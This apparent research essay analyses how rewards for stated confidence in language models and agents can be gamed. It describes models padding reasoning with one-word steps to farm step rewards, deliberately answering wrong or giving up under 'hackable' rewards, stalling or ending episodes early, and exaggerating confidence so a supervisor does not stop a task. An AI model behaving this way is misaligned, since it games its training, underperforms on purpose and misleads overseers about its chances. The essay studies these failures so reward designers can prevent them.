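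The same can happen with an agent's recorded attempts. If a developer trains the 50-step agent to state its confidence at the midpoint of each attempt, every example from step 5 comes from a success. The agent therefore learns to report 100% at step 5, although its chance of success at that step is 50%.

The developer can solve this by choosing the dates from what was known when the question opened, for example by spacing them evenly up to the *scheduled* closing date. If the question has already resolved by one of these dates, the developer can skip that date. This is harmless because a forecaster on that date would also have known whether the question was still open.

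### Overlong responses in language-model training

Language model developers usually limit response length, so a model that is still reasoning at the limit never gives an answer. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DAPO*, a modified version of GRPO, that training penalizes responses cut off this way by default. They think this adds noise, because the reasoning may have been sound but too long. Their *overlong filtering* excludes truncated responses from training. Adding it to ordinary GRPO raised a model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30% to 36%.

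Later results are mixed. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found clear benefits from filtering with a limit of about 8,000 tokens but little benefit with 20,000, where most of the filtered responses were unproductive anyway. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), penalizing truncated responses worked better than filtering them in the final training stage, which had a 32,000-token limit. In *VL Norm* (2025), filtering produced the longest responses of all the methods compared, probably because responses that hit the limit were no longer penalized.

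Coding agents can run out of turns or time as well as tokens. NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)*, a published training recipe, filters out truncated attempts by agents allowed up to 200 turns and an hour per task. But when *SWE-Master* (2026) did the same with its agent, reward declined steadily until training collapsed. The paper attributes the difference from earlier, successful uses of filtering to its starting model and harder data.

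These experiments measured accuracy, length and stability, but did not reward confidence reports. How filtering would affect such reports depends on when the model makes them. If the model states its confidence after its answer, a truncated response contains no report. Every report is therefore scored, whether the answer is right or wrong, and honesty is still optimal. If the model states its confidence before reasoning, or at every step of a longer task, filtering removes reports it has already made. If wrong answers also exceed the length limit more often than right ones, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting more confidence than it has.

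A developer can keep the filter for the correctness reward and still score those early reports by asking the model for the probability that it will answer correctly within the limit, and counting every truncated response as a "no". *DAPO* also includes a milder length penalty, which starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches its maximum at 20,480. This penalty doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so it can change how long the model reasons but not which report is best for a given course of reasoning.

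## Rewards computed on a whole sequence of reports

All the repairs so far score each report separately and add up the scores. Expected calibration error breaks this linearity condition because it compares each stated probability with how often the event happened across all reports of that probability. A report's effect on the reward therefore depends on earlier reports and their outcomes.

### Making up for earlier luck

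Suppose a forecaster knows that an event has a 50% chance of happening on day one and cannot happen on day two. It reports 50% on day one. The table gives the calibration error over both days for two possible reports on day two.

| Result on day one | Honest report of 0% on day two | Report of 50% on day two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 0.25 | 0 |
| No | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The honest forecaster always makes exactly one 50% report, which is off by 0.5 and makes up half of its reports. A forecaster that repeats 50% after a "yes" removes this error, because the event has then happened on exactly one of the two days with that report. After a "no", repeating 50% would increase the error, so this forecaster reports 0%. Before day one, the expected error is 0.125 with this strategy and 0.25 with honest reports, but the strategy raises the expected sum of the two Brier penalties from 0.25 to 0.375.

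Adding a Brier term to the calibration error makes honesty optimal on day two only if the Brier penalty has more than twice the weight of the calibration error. After a "yes", the misreport lowers the calibration error by 0.25 and raises the average Brier penalty by 0.125.

A forecaster can lower its calibration error by misreporting, even over a long sequence. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, consider blocks of three events: a fair coin, a certain "no" and a certain "yes". The forecaster reports 50% for each coin flip, then reports 50% again for whichever certain event has the opposite result. Exactly half of the events it gave 50% then happen, so if it reports the other certain event honestly, its calibration error is zero. An honest forecaster expects an error of 0.17 after one block and 0.013 after a hundred.

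For an agent, a cruder problem arises if the developer computes the error separately for each episode. All the reports in an episode share one outcome, so the calibration error is the average of |q − Y|, which isn't a proper score. The 50-step agent from the earlier example does best by reporting 100% at each of the first ten steps, which gives an expected error of 0.1, compared with 0.3 for honest reports of 50%.

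Pooling many episodes removes this incentive, and an agent that doesn't remember earlier episodes can't adjust its reports to offset their luck. But the agent can still hide what it knows. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) describes people whose true probabilities lie anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster gives almost everyone a different number, so each report forms its own group and differs from the outcome by at least 1/3. A forecaster who reports 50% for everyone has an error of about 0.013 with 1,000 people. Sorting similar reports into bins doesn't remove the incentive. The paper proves that, for all the calibration measures known at the time, replacing every report with the average report never increases the error, whatever the outcomes.

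### Hiding which reports will count

A useful calibration measure should approach zero for a calibrated forecaster as data accumulate, and stay above zero for a miscalibrated one. The Brier score fails the first requirement, because a forecaster who correctly reports 50% for fair coins has a penalty of 0.25 however many flips there are. Researchers have therefore looked for measures that meet both requirements and also make honest reporting optimal, a property they call *truthfulness*.

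Haghtalab and colleagues found that none of the existing measures came close to making honest reports the best strategy. One of them, *smooth calibration error*, treats nearly equal reports almost as if they were equal, so a tiny change in a report changes the error only slightly. Yet for T independent events with probabilities well away from 0 and 1, an honest forecaster's total error grows like the square root of T, while a strategic forecaster can keep its error to a power of the logarithm of T.

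Their fix is to flip a coin for each report to decide whether it counts, compute the smooth calibration error of the reports that remain, and average over all possible coin flips. A forecaster can no longer be sure that a later misreport will cancel an earlier error, because only one of the two may count. In the two-day example, after a "yes", repeating 50% gives a total error of zero if both days count and 0.5 if only one does, which averages 0.25 over the coin flips. The honest report gives a total error of 0.5 whenever day one counts, which also averages 0.25.

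Haghtalab and colleagues prove that, for any distribution of outcomes, an honest forecaster's expected error under this measure is at most a constant multiple of the lowest achievable. This guarantee is loose, because if the constant were 3, a forecaster might still cut its expected error by two thirds by reporting dishonestly. It also doesn't limit how far a forecaster's reports can differ from its beliefs. On day two of the example, 50% and 0% tie, so training a forecaster to minimize this measure would not favor the honest report.

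Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, also require a low error to guarantee that people who act on the forecasts do about as well as they would have with the best single fixed forecast. They prove that no measure can meet this requirement while also approaching zero for honest forecasts of fair coins and remaining approximately truthful for every distribution of outcomes. The requirements conflict because a small difference in a forecast can abruptly change a decision. For example, someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 50% may act differently at 49.9%.

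Their own measure, *step calibration error*, adds up the differences between outcome and report for all reports at or below a threshold, using the threshold that makes this total largest. With the same random selection of reports, it is truthful up to a constant factor if the events are independent. For dependent events, the guarantee requires a little random noise in the true probabilities, so that they can't all exactly equal a threshold, and the guarantee weakens as the noise shrinks.

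### Exact honesty when all reports come first

Hartline and colleagues found the first calibration measure that makes honesty exactly optimal. To calculate it:

1. Pick a random boundary between 0 and 1, and split the reports into those below it and the rest.
2. In each group, add up the differences between report and outcome, and square the total.
3. Add the two squares and divide by T², where T is the number of reports.
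4. Average the result over all possible boundaries.

The expected error is the value that the formula would give with the true probabilities p in place of the outcomes, plus

(p₁(1 − p₁) + … + p_T(1 − p_T)) / T².

The first part is zero for honest reports. The second comes from the randomness of the outcomes, and the reports don't affect it.

The more common squared calibration error divides each group's squared total by the group's size. With k equally large groups of equally uncertain events, chance then adds k times as much error as it would with a single group, so a forecaster can gain by reporting the same probability for many events. Without that division, chance adds the same amount of error however the forecaster groups its reports.

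The proof requires the forecaster to make every report before seeing any outcome. But in the two-day example, the forecaster sees the first outcome before making the second report. After a "yes", the honest report has an error of 0.0625 under this measure, while a repeated 50% has an error of zero.

The outcomes must also be independent. Suppose a forecaster makes two reports about the *same* event, which has a 50% chance of happening. If it reports 50% both times, its expected error is 0.25. If it reports 21% once and 79% once, the error falls to 0.20, because the random boundary often separates the two reports, and their errors are then squared separately rather than added first. An agent's reports within an episode also share an outcome, so a developer who wants the guarantee would have to use one report from each of many independent episodes.

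### Reports made one at a time

Gokul and colleagues prove that exact truthfulness is impossible when outcomes arrive between reports, even if the events are independent. For example, a forecaster might face 20 fair coin flips followed by 20 events that are certain to be "yes". There is about a one in a million chance that every flip comes up "no", which leaves an honest forecaster with 20 reports of 50% for events that all failed to happen. If it then keeps reporting 50% for the certain events, its record will look perfectly calibrated. Any measure that ignores the order of the reports and gives calibrated records a lower error will reward those false reports.

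For measures that take order into account, the proof starts with a calibrated sequence and replaces one report at a time until the sequence is miscalibrated. The expected error is higher at the end, so at least one replacement raised it. At that step, after some history, the forecaster would do better by keeping the dishonest report than by switching to the honest one.

This incentive can be extremely small. Gokul and colleagues subtract an allowance for bad luck from an ordinary calibration error, count anything below zero as zero, and add a small multiple of the average Brier penalty. An honest forecaster rarely exceeds the allowance, so it has almost nothing to gain from manipulating its record. The Brier term also gives every forecaster some unavoidable error, which limits the percentage by which manipulation can reduce the total error.

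With 10,000 reports, an allowance of 0.1 and a weight of 0.1 on the Brier term, the paper's bounds for one version of the measure put the honest forecaster's expected error within 0.01% of the lowest achievable. But the measure then counts calibration errors below 0.1 as zero, which would hide many of the distortions described in earlier sections. A developer who only wants honest reports can use the sum of Brier scores, which needs no allowance.

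### Measuring without rewarding

A developer can safely report calibration error as a description of a model's performance if it doesn't affect the model's reward or the choice of which model to keep. For example, a developer can train with a Brier score for each answer, as Damani and colleagues do, and report the calibration error afterwards. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) likewise reports calibration error when comparing judges of language-model answers, but it bases its conclusions on the Brier and logarithmic scores because a judge that always states the overall success rate can have a calibration error of zero.

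A developer who chose models by calibration error could pick a less accurate one, as results from Tan and colleagues show. On one set of questions, a model trained only to minimize its Brier penalty got almost every answer wrong and reported almost no confidence, which gave it a calibration error of 0.005. A model also trained on correctness answered 63% of the questions correctly but had a higher calibration error of 0.042.

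Lu (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, found that changing the number of bins, which is an arbitrary choice, can reverse the ranking of models under measures that aren't truthful. Rankings were more stable under a truthful measure.

### Prizes for the best total score

Choosing a winner can distort reports even if each forecaster's total is a sum of proper scores. Suppose two forecasters compete to predict one event. The first reports 90%, and the second believes the probability is 80%. If the second reports honestly, she gets the better score only when the event doesn't happen, so she expects a 20% chance of winning. Reporting 91% would raise that chance to 80%.

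Witkowski and colleagues give this example and a real one. The winner of a 2017 college basketball prediction contest on the data science platform Kaggle modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

*Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) analyses forecasting contests in which everyone knows the same probabilities. With enough competitors, everyone reports either 0% or 100% for each event. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, roughly 70% of a large crowd reports 100% and the rest report 0%. The share reporting 100% therefore reveals the probability, but the winner is someone who guessed right. The number of competitors needed grows quickly with the number of events. For ten fair coins, the result covers contests with at least 2,048 forecasters.

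*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that honesty is not always the best strategy, even in a long contest. A forecaster who is far ahead can protect the lead by moving towards the others' reports, which lowers the forecaster's expected score but also makes the score less variable.

For example, suppose a forecaster knows that each of 100 independent events has a 60% chance of happening, while the only rival reports 50% for all of them. An honest forecaster wins about 84% of the time. One who reports 55% wins 94% of the time, and one who reports 51% wins 97% of the time, because any report just above 50% beats the rival whenever more than half of the events happen. (The rival might respond by changing strategy too.)

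Monroe and colleagues also prove that two forecasters will report approximately honestly if they are closely matched and sufficiently uncertain about each other's scores. The possible distortion shrinks as the number of events grows, as long as the contest stays close. If one forecaster is consistently better, the result becomes more predictable as events are added, and the contest eventually stops being close.

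### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest can't make honesty strictly optimal if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. There are infinitely many possible reports but only finitely many ways to assign the prize, so some different reports must do equally well. Their solution is a lottery. If R is a proper score between 0 and 1, and there are n forecasters, each forecaster wins with probability

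1/n + (1/n)·(own R − average R of the others).

These probabilities add up to one. A forecaster can't influence the others' scores, so their chance of winning is highest when their own expected score is highest. In the 80% example, with R = 1 − (q − Y)², reporting honestly gives a 50.5% chance of winning and reporting 95% gives 49.4%.

An organizer might instead divide each forecaster's score by the sum of everyone's scores. This also produces probabilities, but the sum depends on the outcome, so dividing by it gives some outcomes more weight than others. In the same example, the best report would be 72%. Normalizing rewards within a group of training attempts can cause a related problem.

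For several events, the organizer can average the winning probabilities, which is equivalent to picking one event at random and holding the lottery on it. Honesty remains optimal even if the events are related. But the lottery is a poor way to find the best forecaster, whose chance of winning against n - 1 others is never more than 2/n, or 2% in a contest with 100 people.

Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version, which holds a separate lottery for every event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of events grows. For honesty to be optimal, forecasters must also believe that one event provides no information about the others or about competitors' reports on them. Both versions require a score with fixed upper and lower limits, which rules out the logarithmic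 score.

The second version may need a very large number of events. According to *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023), the number needed to find a nearly best forecaster grows like n·log n, compared with log n for a method that is only approximately truthful. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) defines "approximately" more strictly than the work on calibration measures does. Under its definition, a forecaster must always have a better option than misreporting their belief by more than a set amount, which limits the size of the misreport as well as the gain from it.

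If several agents forecast the same task at every step, all their reports are about the same outcome, so the version with separate lotteries doesn't guarantee honesty. The single lottery can still guarantee it if the organizer draws one step from all the planned steps and gives every agent an equal chance of winning if the task ended before that step.

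## When the agent can choose how long to go on, or whether to succeed

An agent working on a task often decides when to submit its answer, and it can usually fail if it chooses to. A formula that keeps every report honest can therefore still make the agent stall, give up, or give a wrong answer on purpose.

### Adding a constant to every score

Adding 1 to a Brier reward doesn't change the best single report. If every episode lasts 50 steps, adding 1 at each step raises every total by 50, so it doesn't change the agent's best actions either. This is no longer true if the agent controls the length. An honest agent with belief p expects

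a − p(1 − p)

from one more step, where a is the constant. With a = 1, this is at least 0.75, so the agent gains from every extra step. With a = 0, it is negative whenever the agent is unsure of the outcome, so the agent gains by ending the episode.

Suppose the agent with at most 50 steps discovers at step 10 that it can finish the task whenever it likes. If the step reward is 1 − (q − Y)², the agent can report 100% for another 40 steps, finish at step 50 and earn 40 extra points. Those reports are honest, because the agent will succeed. If the step reward is −(q − Y)², stalling earns nothing. But an agent that stays 50% confident of success then loses 0.25 per step, and it can stop the losses by ending the episode with a poor answer.

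No constant a solves both problems. With a = 0.25, an agent that is 50% confident expects a reward of zero from another step, but one that is 90% confident expects 0.16, so it still gains by stalling.

Reinforcement learning researchers have known about this effect since at least the 1990s. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give a simple example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. An agent on a grid loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. If it gains a point per step instead, its best strategy is never to arrive. A developer who learns the reward from people's choices between equally long clips of behaviour can't tell the two cases apart, because adding a constant to the reward for every step changes both clips' totals by the same amount. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers often make every task last a fixed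 time.

The effect caused trouble in imitation learning, where a classifier learns to tell an agent's moves from an expert's, and the agent earns more for moves that look like the expert's. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows that one common version of this reward, which is always positive, encourages agents to circle near the expert's path, while another, which is always negative, encourages them to end the episode early.

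In their example, the expert reaches a goal in two moves. The agent makes the first move, goes back, makes it again and then continues to the goal. The backward move earns almost nothing, since the expert never makes it, but the agent collects the reward for the first move twice. Even with a classifier fully trained to tell the two routes apart, the detour earns 37% more than the expert's route at a discount factor of 0.99. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this *survival bias*.

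This happens because the software gives a reward of zero for all the time after an episode ends, which is worse than any positive reward and better than any negative one. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove that an idealized agent that knows exactly how its environment works behaves the same way. It avoids any action certain to end its existence when all rewards are positive, and takes such an action if it can when they are all negative. Kostrikov and colleagues solved the problem in imitation learning by having the classifier also learn a reward for the period after the end.

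A designer can add step rewards without changing the best behaviour if those rewards cancel out. The standard method gives each situation a value, called its potential, and rewards the agent for the change in potential at each step. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in tasks that can end, the final potential must meet a condition, such as being zero at every possible ending. An agent could therefore receive an extra point per step only if it lost all of those points at the end, which turns 1 − (q − Y)² back into −(q − Y)².

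Language models exploit positive step rewards too. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded each reasoning step according to another model's estimate of whether it was correct. The model learned to pad its solutions with steps of a single word or an emoji. A step containing only the word "ready" earned 0.12. On one problem, which asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the model earned a total of 146.42, though a correct answer was worth only one point.

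The model may also control what counts as a step. In one training run described in *Stop Summation* (2025), the method penalized solutions with more steps, and the model learned to write its whole solution as a single step.

Gao and colleagues tested two fixes. One subtracts a threshold from each step's reward and caps the result at zero, so that extra steps can't raise the total. The other uses the differences between neighbouring steps' rewards, so that most of the rewards cancel in the total. Neither suits confidence scores, because taking differences would leave most reports with no effect on the total, and capping makes a proper score improper. For example, if the first 0.04 of each Brier penalty were ignored, an agent that is 90% confident would do best by reporting 80%.

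### Stopping while ahead

The agent can exploit an average in another way if it learns how well it has done before deciding whether to continue. Suppose it forecasts independent events that each have a 90% chance of happening, and it can stop after one or two of them. An honest report of 90% receives a penalty of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is 0.09.

If the first event happens, the agent stops with an average penalty of 0.01. If it doesn't, the agent continues, and the second event brings the expected average down to (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45. Over both cases, the expected average is

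0.9·0.01 + 0.1·0.45 = 0.054.

The agent has cut its penalty by 40% without forecasting any better. This option also makes the first report's weight depend on the outcome, because the report counts for the whole average if the event happens but only half of it otherwise. The best first report is therefore 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05), or about 95%, which lowers the expected average slightly further, to 0.052. If the agent can continue for as long as it likes, it can wait after a bad start until the average falls back to 0.09, so even with honest reports its expected average is at most 0.018.

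With a sum, the agent can't exploit luck in this way. If we subtract 0.09 from each penalty, each resulting term has an expected value of zero whatever happened before. By the *optional stopping theorem*, the expected total of these terms is also zero for any rule that stops at or before a fixed limit and doesn't use knowledge of the future. The expected sum of the penalties is therefore 0.09 times the expected number of events. In the example, the agent that stops while it is ahead forecasts 1.1 events on average, so its expected total penalty is 0.099. It could reduce this to 0.09 by stopping after one event regardless of the result, because the sum still rewards ending early.

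Mathematicians have studied the version with averages since the 1960s as the Chow–Robbins game. A player flips a fair coin as often as they like and then receives the proportion of heads as a payoff. Häggström and Wästlund (2012) calculate in *Rigorous computer analysis of the Chow-Robbins game* that the best strategy has an expected payoff of about 0.793. The player should stop if the first flip is heads, continue at two heads and one tail, and stop at five heads and three tails.

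Their result also shows how far this kind of stopping can distort a report. If a forecaster honestly reports 50% for each flip, its average penalty is 0.25 whenever it stops. If it reports a 100% chance of heads every time, its average penalty is the proportion of tails, which the best stopping strategy reduces to an expected 0.207. If the forecaster must give the same report for every flip, the best one is about 79%, with an expected average penalty of 0.164. That report matches the expected proportion of heads when the forecaster stops, even though the forecaster knows the coin is fair.

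The game also has an optimal stopping rule for independent draws from any other distribution with finite variance, which includes Brier penalties. Dvoretzky proved this in 1967, according to *On the Sn/n-Problem* (2019). The exact rule can be hard to calculate. *Exact Solution to the Chow-Robbins Game for almost all n* (2022) appeared more than half a century after the original problem. But an agent can benefit without knowing the exact rule, since in the two-event example it only has to stop after a good result.

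An agent can do this only if it learns the outcomes along the way, as a coding agent does when it runs tests. A model that states its confidence after each sentence of a long answer, as in *LoVeC*, gets no such feedback. But it can still improve its average score by writing only sentences it is sure about.

### Rewarding correct answers as well as honest confidence

A model that answers questions can control the outcome more crudely, by giving an answer it knows is wrong. Suppose its only reward is a Brier score for its stated confidence. If it has a chance p of being right and reports p, its expected reward is −p(1 − p). This reaches its maximum, zero, when the model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. Any model can therefore get the maximum reward by deliberately answering wrong and reporting zero confidence, even on a hard question that few models could be sure of getting right.

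Damani and colleagues therefore add a point for a correct answer. Their method, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), gives an honest model an expected reward of

p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and then stating how likely that is.

RLCR was tested on a model with seven billion parameters, using questions that require information from several paragraphs, some of which had been removed. The calibration error was 0.37 after training on correctness alone and 0.03 after training with RLCR, while accuracy was nearly the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other sets of questions, RLCR reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large.

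RLCR also asks the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but the reward seems to matter more than this instruction. The same instruction reduced the calibration error of the model trained only on correctness from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

The logarithmic score is less suitable here. If the reward is 1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, an honest model with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.19. It can get zero by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence. The deliberate wrong answer has a higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%.

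### When a wrong answer pays better

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards have this flaw, and call them *hackable*. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. They prove that, for proper rewards, honest effort is optimal at every level of ability exactly when f(q) is at least g(q) as q approaches zero.

An honest model's expected reward increases with its chance of success p at a rate of f(p) − g(p). Its report also changes with p, but this doesn't affect the rate, because a tiny change from the best report has almost no effect on the expected reward. Under a proper rule, f never falls and g never rises as confidence goes up, so f(p) − g(p) is smallest at p = 0. If f is at least as large as g there, the same is true at every p, and a better chance of success never lowers the expected reward.

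Consider one point for a right answer minus k Brier penalties. At a confidence of zero, a right answer earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns nothing, so the reward is safe only if k is at most 1. In general, an honest model expects

p − k·p(1 − p) = p·(1 − k(1 − p)),

which is negative if p is below 1 − 1/k. With k = 2, a model with a 40% chance of being right expects −0.08, so it would do better to write nonsense and report 0%. Failing only some of the time is never the best option, because the expected reward is a curve that bends upwards and is therefore highest at one end of the range the model can reach.

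Tan and colleagues also connect safe rewards with a quiz proposed by Kalai et al., which has a threshold t and gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A player should answer only if their chance of being right is above t. Every safe reward is equivalent to entering the model in a weighted collection of these quizzes with different thresholds, where the model answers every quiz whose threshold is below its stated confidence. The designer can also add fixed amounts for right and wrong answers, as long as the amount for right answers is at least as large. A model that tries to be right and reports its confidence honestly never has a negative expected score in any of these quizzes, and a deliberate wrong answer never scores above 0.

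A model with three billion parameters was trained on several sets of questions to test whether models exploit hackable rewards. The table shows the model's accuracy on questions with some of the source paragraphs missing.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus one Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
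| Correctness minus two Brier penalties | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus the logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Under two Brier penalties, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, which suggests that the model mostly gave up on the questions it was least likely to get right. Sometimes it answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0%.

Models only sometimes acted on the incentive that the theory predicted. On one set of mathematics problems, accuracy under two Brier penalties fell to almost zero at every level of difficulty, even on the easy problems, where a model trained only on correctness was right 53% of the time. On another set, the same reward had hardly any effect, even on hard problems that the model solved only 32% of the time. A model can learn that deliberate failure earns more reward only if it happens to try it during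 training.

A designer can keep the logarithmic score from rewarding deliberate failure by giving it a small enough weight and setting a minimum confidence. Tan and colleagues found no sign of deliberate failure with a minimum confidence of 1/202 and a weight of about 0.19.

Some designers may want a model to decline questions that it would probably get wrong. If "Unknown" counts as a wrong answer, subtracting the Brier penalty multiplied by k = 1/(1 − t) makes declining better when the model's chance of being right is below t. Tan and colleagues instead subtract constants from a safe reward. Their parameter is the chance of being right at which an honest model's expected reward is lowest, although they describe it as the confidence below which declining is better. For example, if the safe reward is RLCR and the parameter is 20%, a model with a 30% chance of being right expects 0.01 from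 an honest attempt and 0.04 from declining with a confidence of 0%. Declining remains better until the chance of being right reaches 40%.

### One point for success and ten reports

The condition on k has serious consequences for agents that report at every step. Suppose an agent gets one point for completing its task and a Brier penalty for each of n reports, and that its belief p stays the same throughout. It expects

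p − n·p(1 − p),

which is the formula above with k = n. If it fails on purpose and reports 0% every time, it gets zero. Deliberate failure is therefore better whenever the chance of success is below 1 − 1/n.

| Number of reports | Deliberate failure is better if the chance of success is below |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% (never) |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 98% |

With ten reports, an agent with an 80% chance of success expects 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8 from an honest attempt. Each part of this reward looks sensible, and the reports remain honest, since an agent that has decided to fail is right to report 0%. An evaluator who checked only calibration would therefore miss the problem.

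The incentive is weaker if the agent finds out quickly how the task will go. If the agent with an 80% chance learns after its first report whether it will succeed, only that report has an expected penalty, and an honest attempt is worth 0.8 − 0.16 = 0.64. The incentive also weakens as the episode goes on, because the agent can't undo the penalties it already has. At a steady 85% chance of success, an agent would rather fail if it has ten reports left, but would rather succeed if it has five.

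Using 1 − (q − Y)² makes the problem worse if success ends the episode. Suppose the 50-step agent is certain it can succeed at step 10. It gets 11 points if it does, ten for its reports and one for success, but 50 points if it deliberately fails and reports 0% at every step.

Dividing the scores by the planned horizon removes the incentive to fail. The Brier penalties then have a total weight of at most 1, however many reports the agent makes, so the reward meets Tan and colleagues' condition. An honest attempt is worth at least p² if the belief stays the same. This also holds if the belief changes, because learning more can only lower the expected penalty on later reports. Making success worth one point per planned step, instead of dividing the scores, has the same effect. Dividing by the number of steps *taken* would also limit the total weight to 1, but it would distort the reports.

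Dividing the penalties by the planned horizon still leaves the agent some incentive to stop early. Suppose an agent with a planned horizon of 50 steps has an answer with a 50% chance of being right. It can submit the answer now or spend ten more steps improving it, with a penalty for its report at each step. With the penalties divided by 50, the extra work is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success to at least 55%. Without the division, the chance would have to rise to at least 95%.

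If the designer divides 1 − (q − Y)² by the horizon instead, the agent has a reason to stall. An agent certain of success gets 1.2 points if it finishes at step 10 and 2 points if it finishes at step 50. It still prefers success to failure, but the user may have to wait longer for the answer.

The designer can shrink both effects by giving the confidence scores less weight relative to success. At a tenth of the weight, ten more steps of work are worth taking if they raise the chance of success from 50% to 50.5%. The best reports stay the same, but the agent gains less from giving them. Reporting 60% instead of 50% at one of the 50 steps would lower its expected reward by only 0.00002, which is easily lost in the noise of training.

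### Paying for evidence

An agent can also lower its expected penalty by learning more before it reports. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) studies how much a scoring rule encourages this. In its model, a coin has an unknown chance of landing heads, and every chance from 0% to 100% is equally likely. A forecaster can flip the coin today, at a fixed cost per flip, before reporting the chance that it lands heads tomorrow.

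Under any strictly proper rule, one more flip raises the expected score, before the deduction for the flip itself. With the Brier score, the expected penalty after n flips is (n + 3)/(6(n + 2)). It falls from 0.25 with no flips to 0.222 with one and 0.208 with two, but never goes below 0.167, because even a forecaster who knows the coin's bias exactly can't be sure how a flip will land.

The size of the reward therefore affects how many flips the forecaster makes, though it has no effect on the honest report. If each flip costs 0.001 and the forecaster chooses the number in advance, 11 flips are worth paying for. Doubling the score raises that number to 16. Neyman and colleagues prove that when each flip costs little, the expected error of the forecaster's estimate is proportional to the fourth root of that cost. Halving the error therefore requires a reward about sixteen times as large.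 They also derive an index for comparing scoring rules that pay the same on average, and find the rule that encourages the most precise estimates.

Dividing by a planned horizon of 50 reduces the value of a first flip just before the last report to 0.0006, which no longer exceeds the 0.001 penalty for flipping. A flip before the first report improves all fifty reports and is still worth 0.028 in total. An agent scored at every step therefore has a much stronger incentive to investigate early than to check its conclusions at the end.

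Li and Libgober (2023), in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, consider a forecaster who decides each day whether to keep investigating. Their example is an analyst hired by a client to search a company's accounts for red flags before an investment. The client can't see whether the analyst is working or what the analyst has found, and can base the reward only on the reports and the eventual outcome. They ask whether a single report at the end is enough for the client to get the most work out of the analyst, or whether the client must also ask for reports along the way.

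The best incentive depends on what the analyst currently believes. If the analyst already expects success and the reward for correctly predicting it is generous, the analyst may as well stop searching and predict success. As the search goes on without a discovery, the analyst's belief changes, so the rewards that encouraged work on the first day may not encourage it on the thirtieth.

Even so, a single final report is enough if finding nothing doesn't change the analyst's belief, if any discovery settles the question, or if discoveries can point in only one direction. Reports along the way can help only if discoveries are inconclusive and can point either way, and the investigation lasts long enough (two periods are too few).

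When the client does vary the reward over time, offering more for later reports encourages the analyst to "shirk-and-lie" rather than keep working, as Li and Libgober show. The analyst can stop working, wait for the better terms, and then report as if the search had continued. In the contracts that get the most work out of the analyst, the reward available to someone who has found nothing never rises over time.

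## When the report decides whether the episode continues

An agent that can't end an episode itself may still influence someone who can. Suppose a supervisor stops a task whenever the agent reports a chance of success below 70%. The agent believes the chance is 60% and expects to keep believing this through ten more scored steps if the task continues. Each report scores 1 − (q − Y)², where q is the reported probability and Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. The expected score is 0.76 for an honest report and 0.75 for a report of 70%. An honest report ends the task, so the agent expects 0.76 points in total. If it reports 70% at every step, the task continues and it expects 8.25 points over the eleven steps.

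The supervisor then learns nothing from the threshold, because even an agent that is certain to fail does best by reporting 70%, which earns it 0.51 each time.

Stopping the task also hides the outcome. If a human takes over, the supervisor learns whether the human succeeds, not whether the agent would have, so nobody can score the honest report of 60%. Outside limits can also hide outcomes, but here the agent's report determines whether the outcome is hidden. If unscored reports earn zero, the agent gains by exaggerating even in its last report, when no later rewards are at stake. With −(q − Y)², the agent gains by understating instead, because zero is the best possible score. An agent that believes 90% could report 69% to get the task stopped and avoid an expected penalty of 0.09.

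A reward for finishing the task makes exaggeration even more attractive. If success is worth one point, the agent loses 0.6 points on average when it is stopped, which is sixty times what it loses from one exaggerated report.

### Forecasts that guide a decision

Researchers have studied this problem in *decision markets*, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders forecast what would happen under each action, and a decision maker uses the forecasts to choose an action. Hanson suggested scoring only the forecasts for the chosen action, since nobody sees what the other actions would have led to. In 2010, the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm pointed out that this can reward traders for lying.

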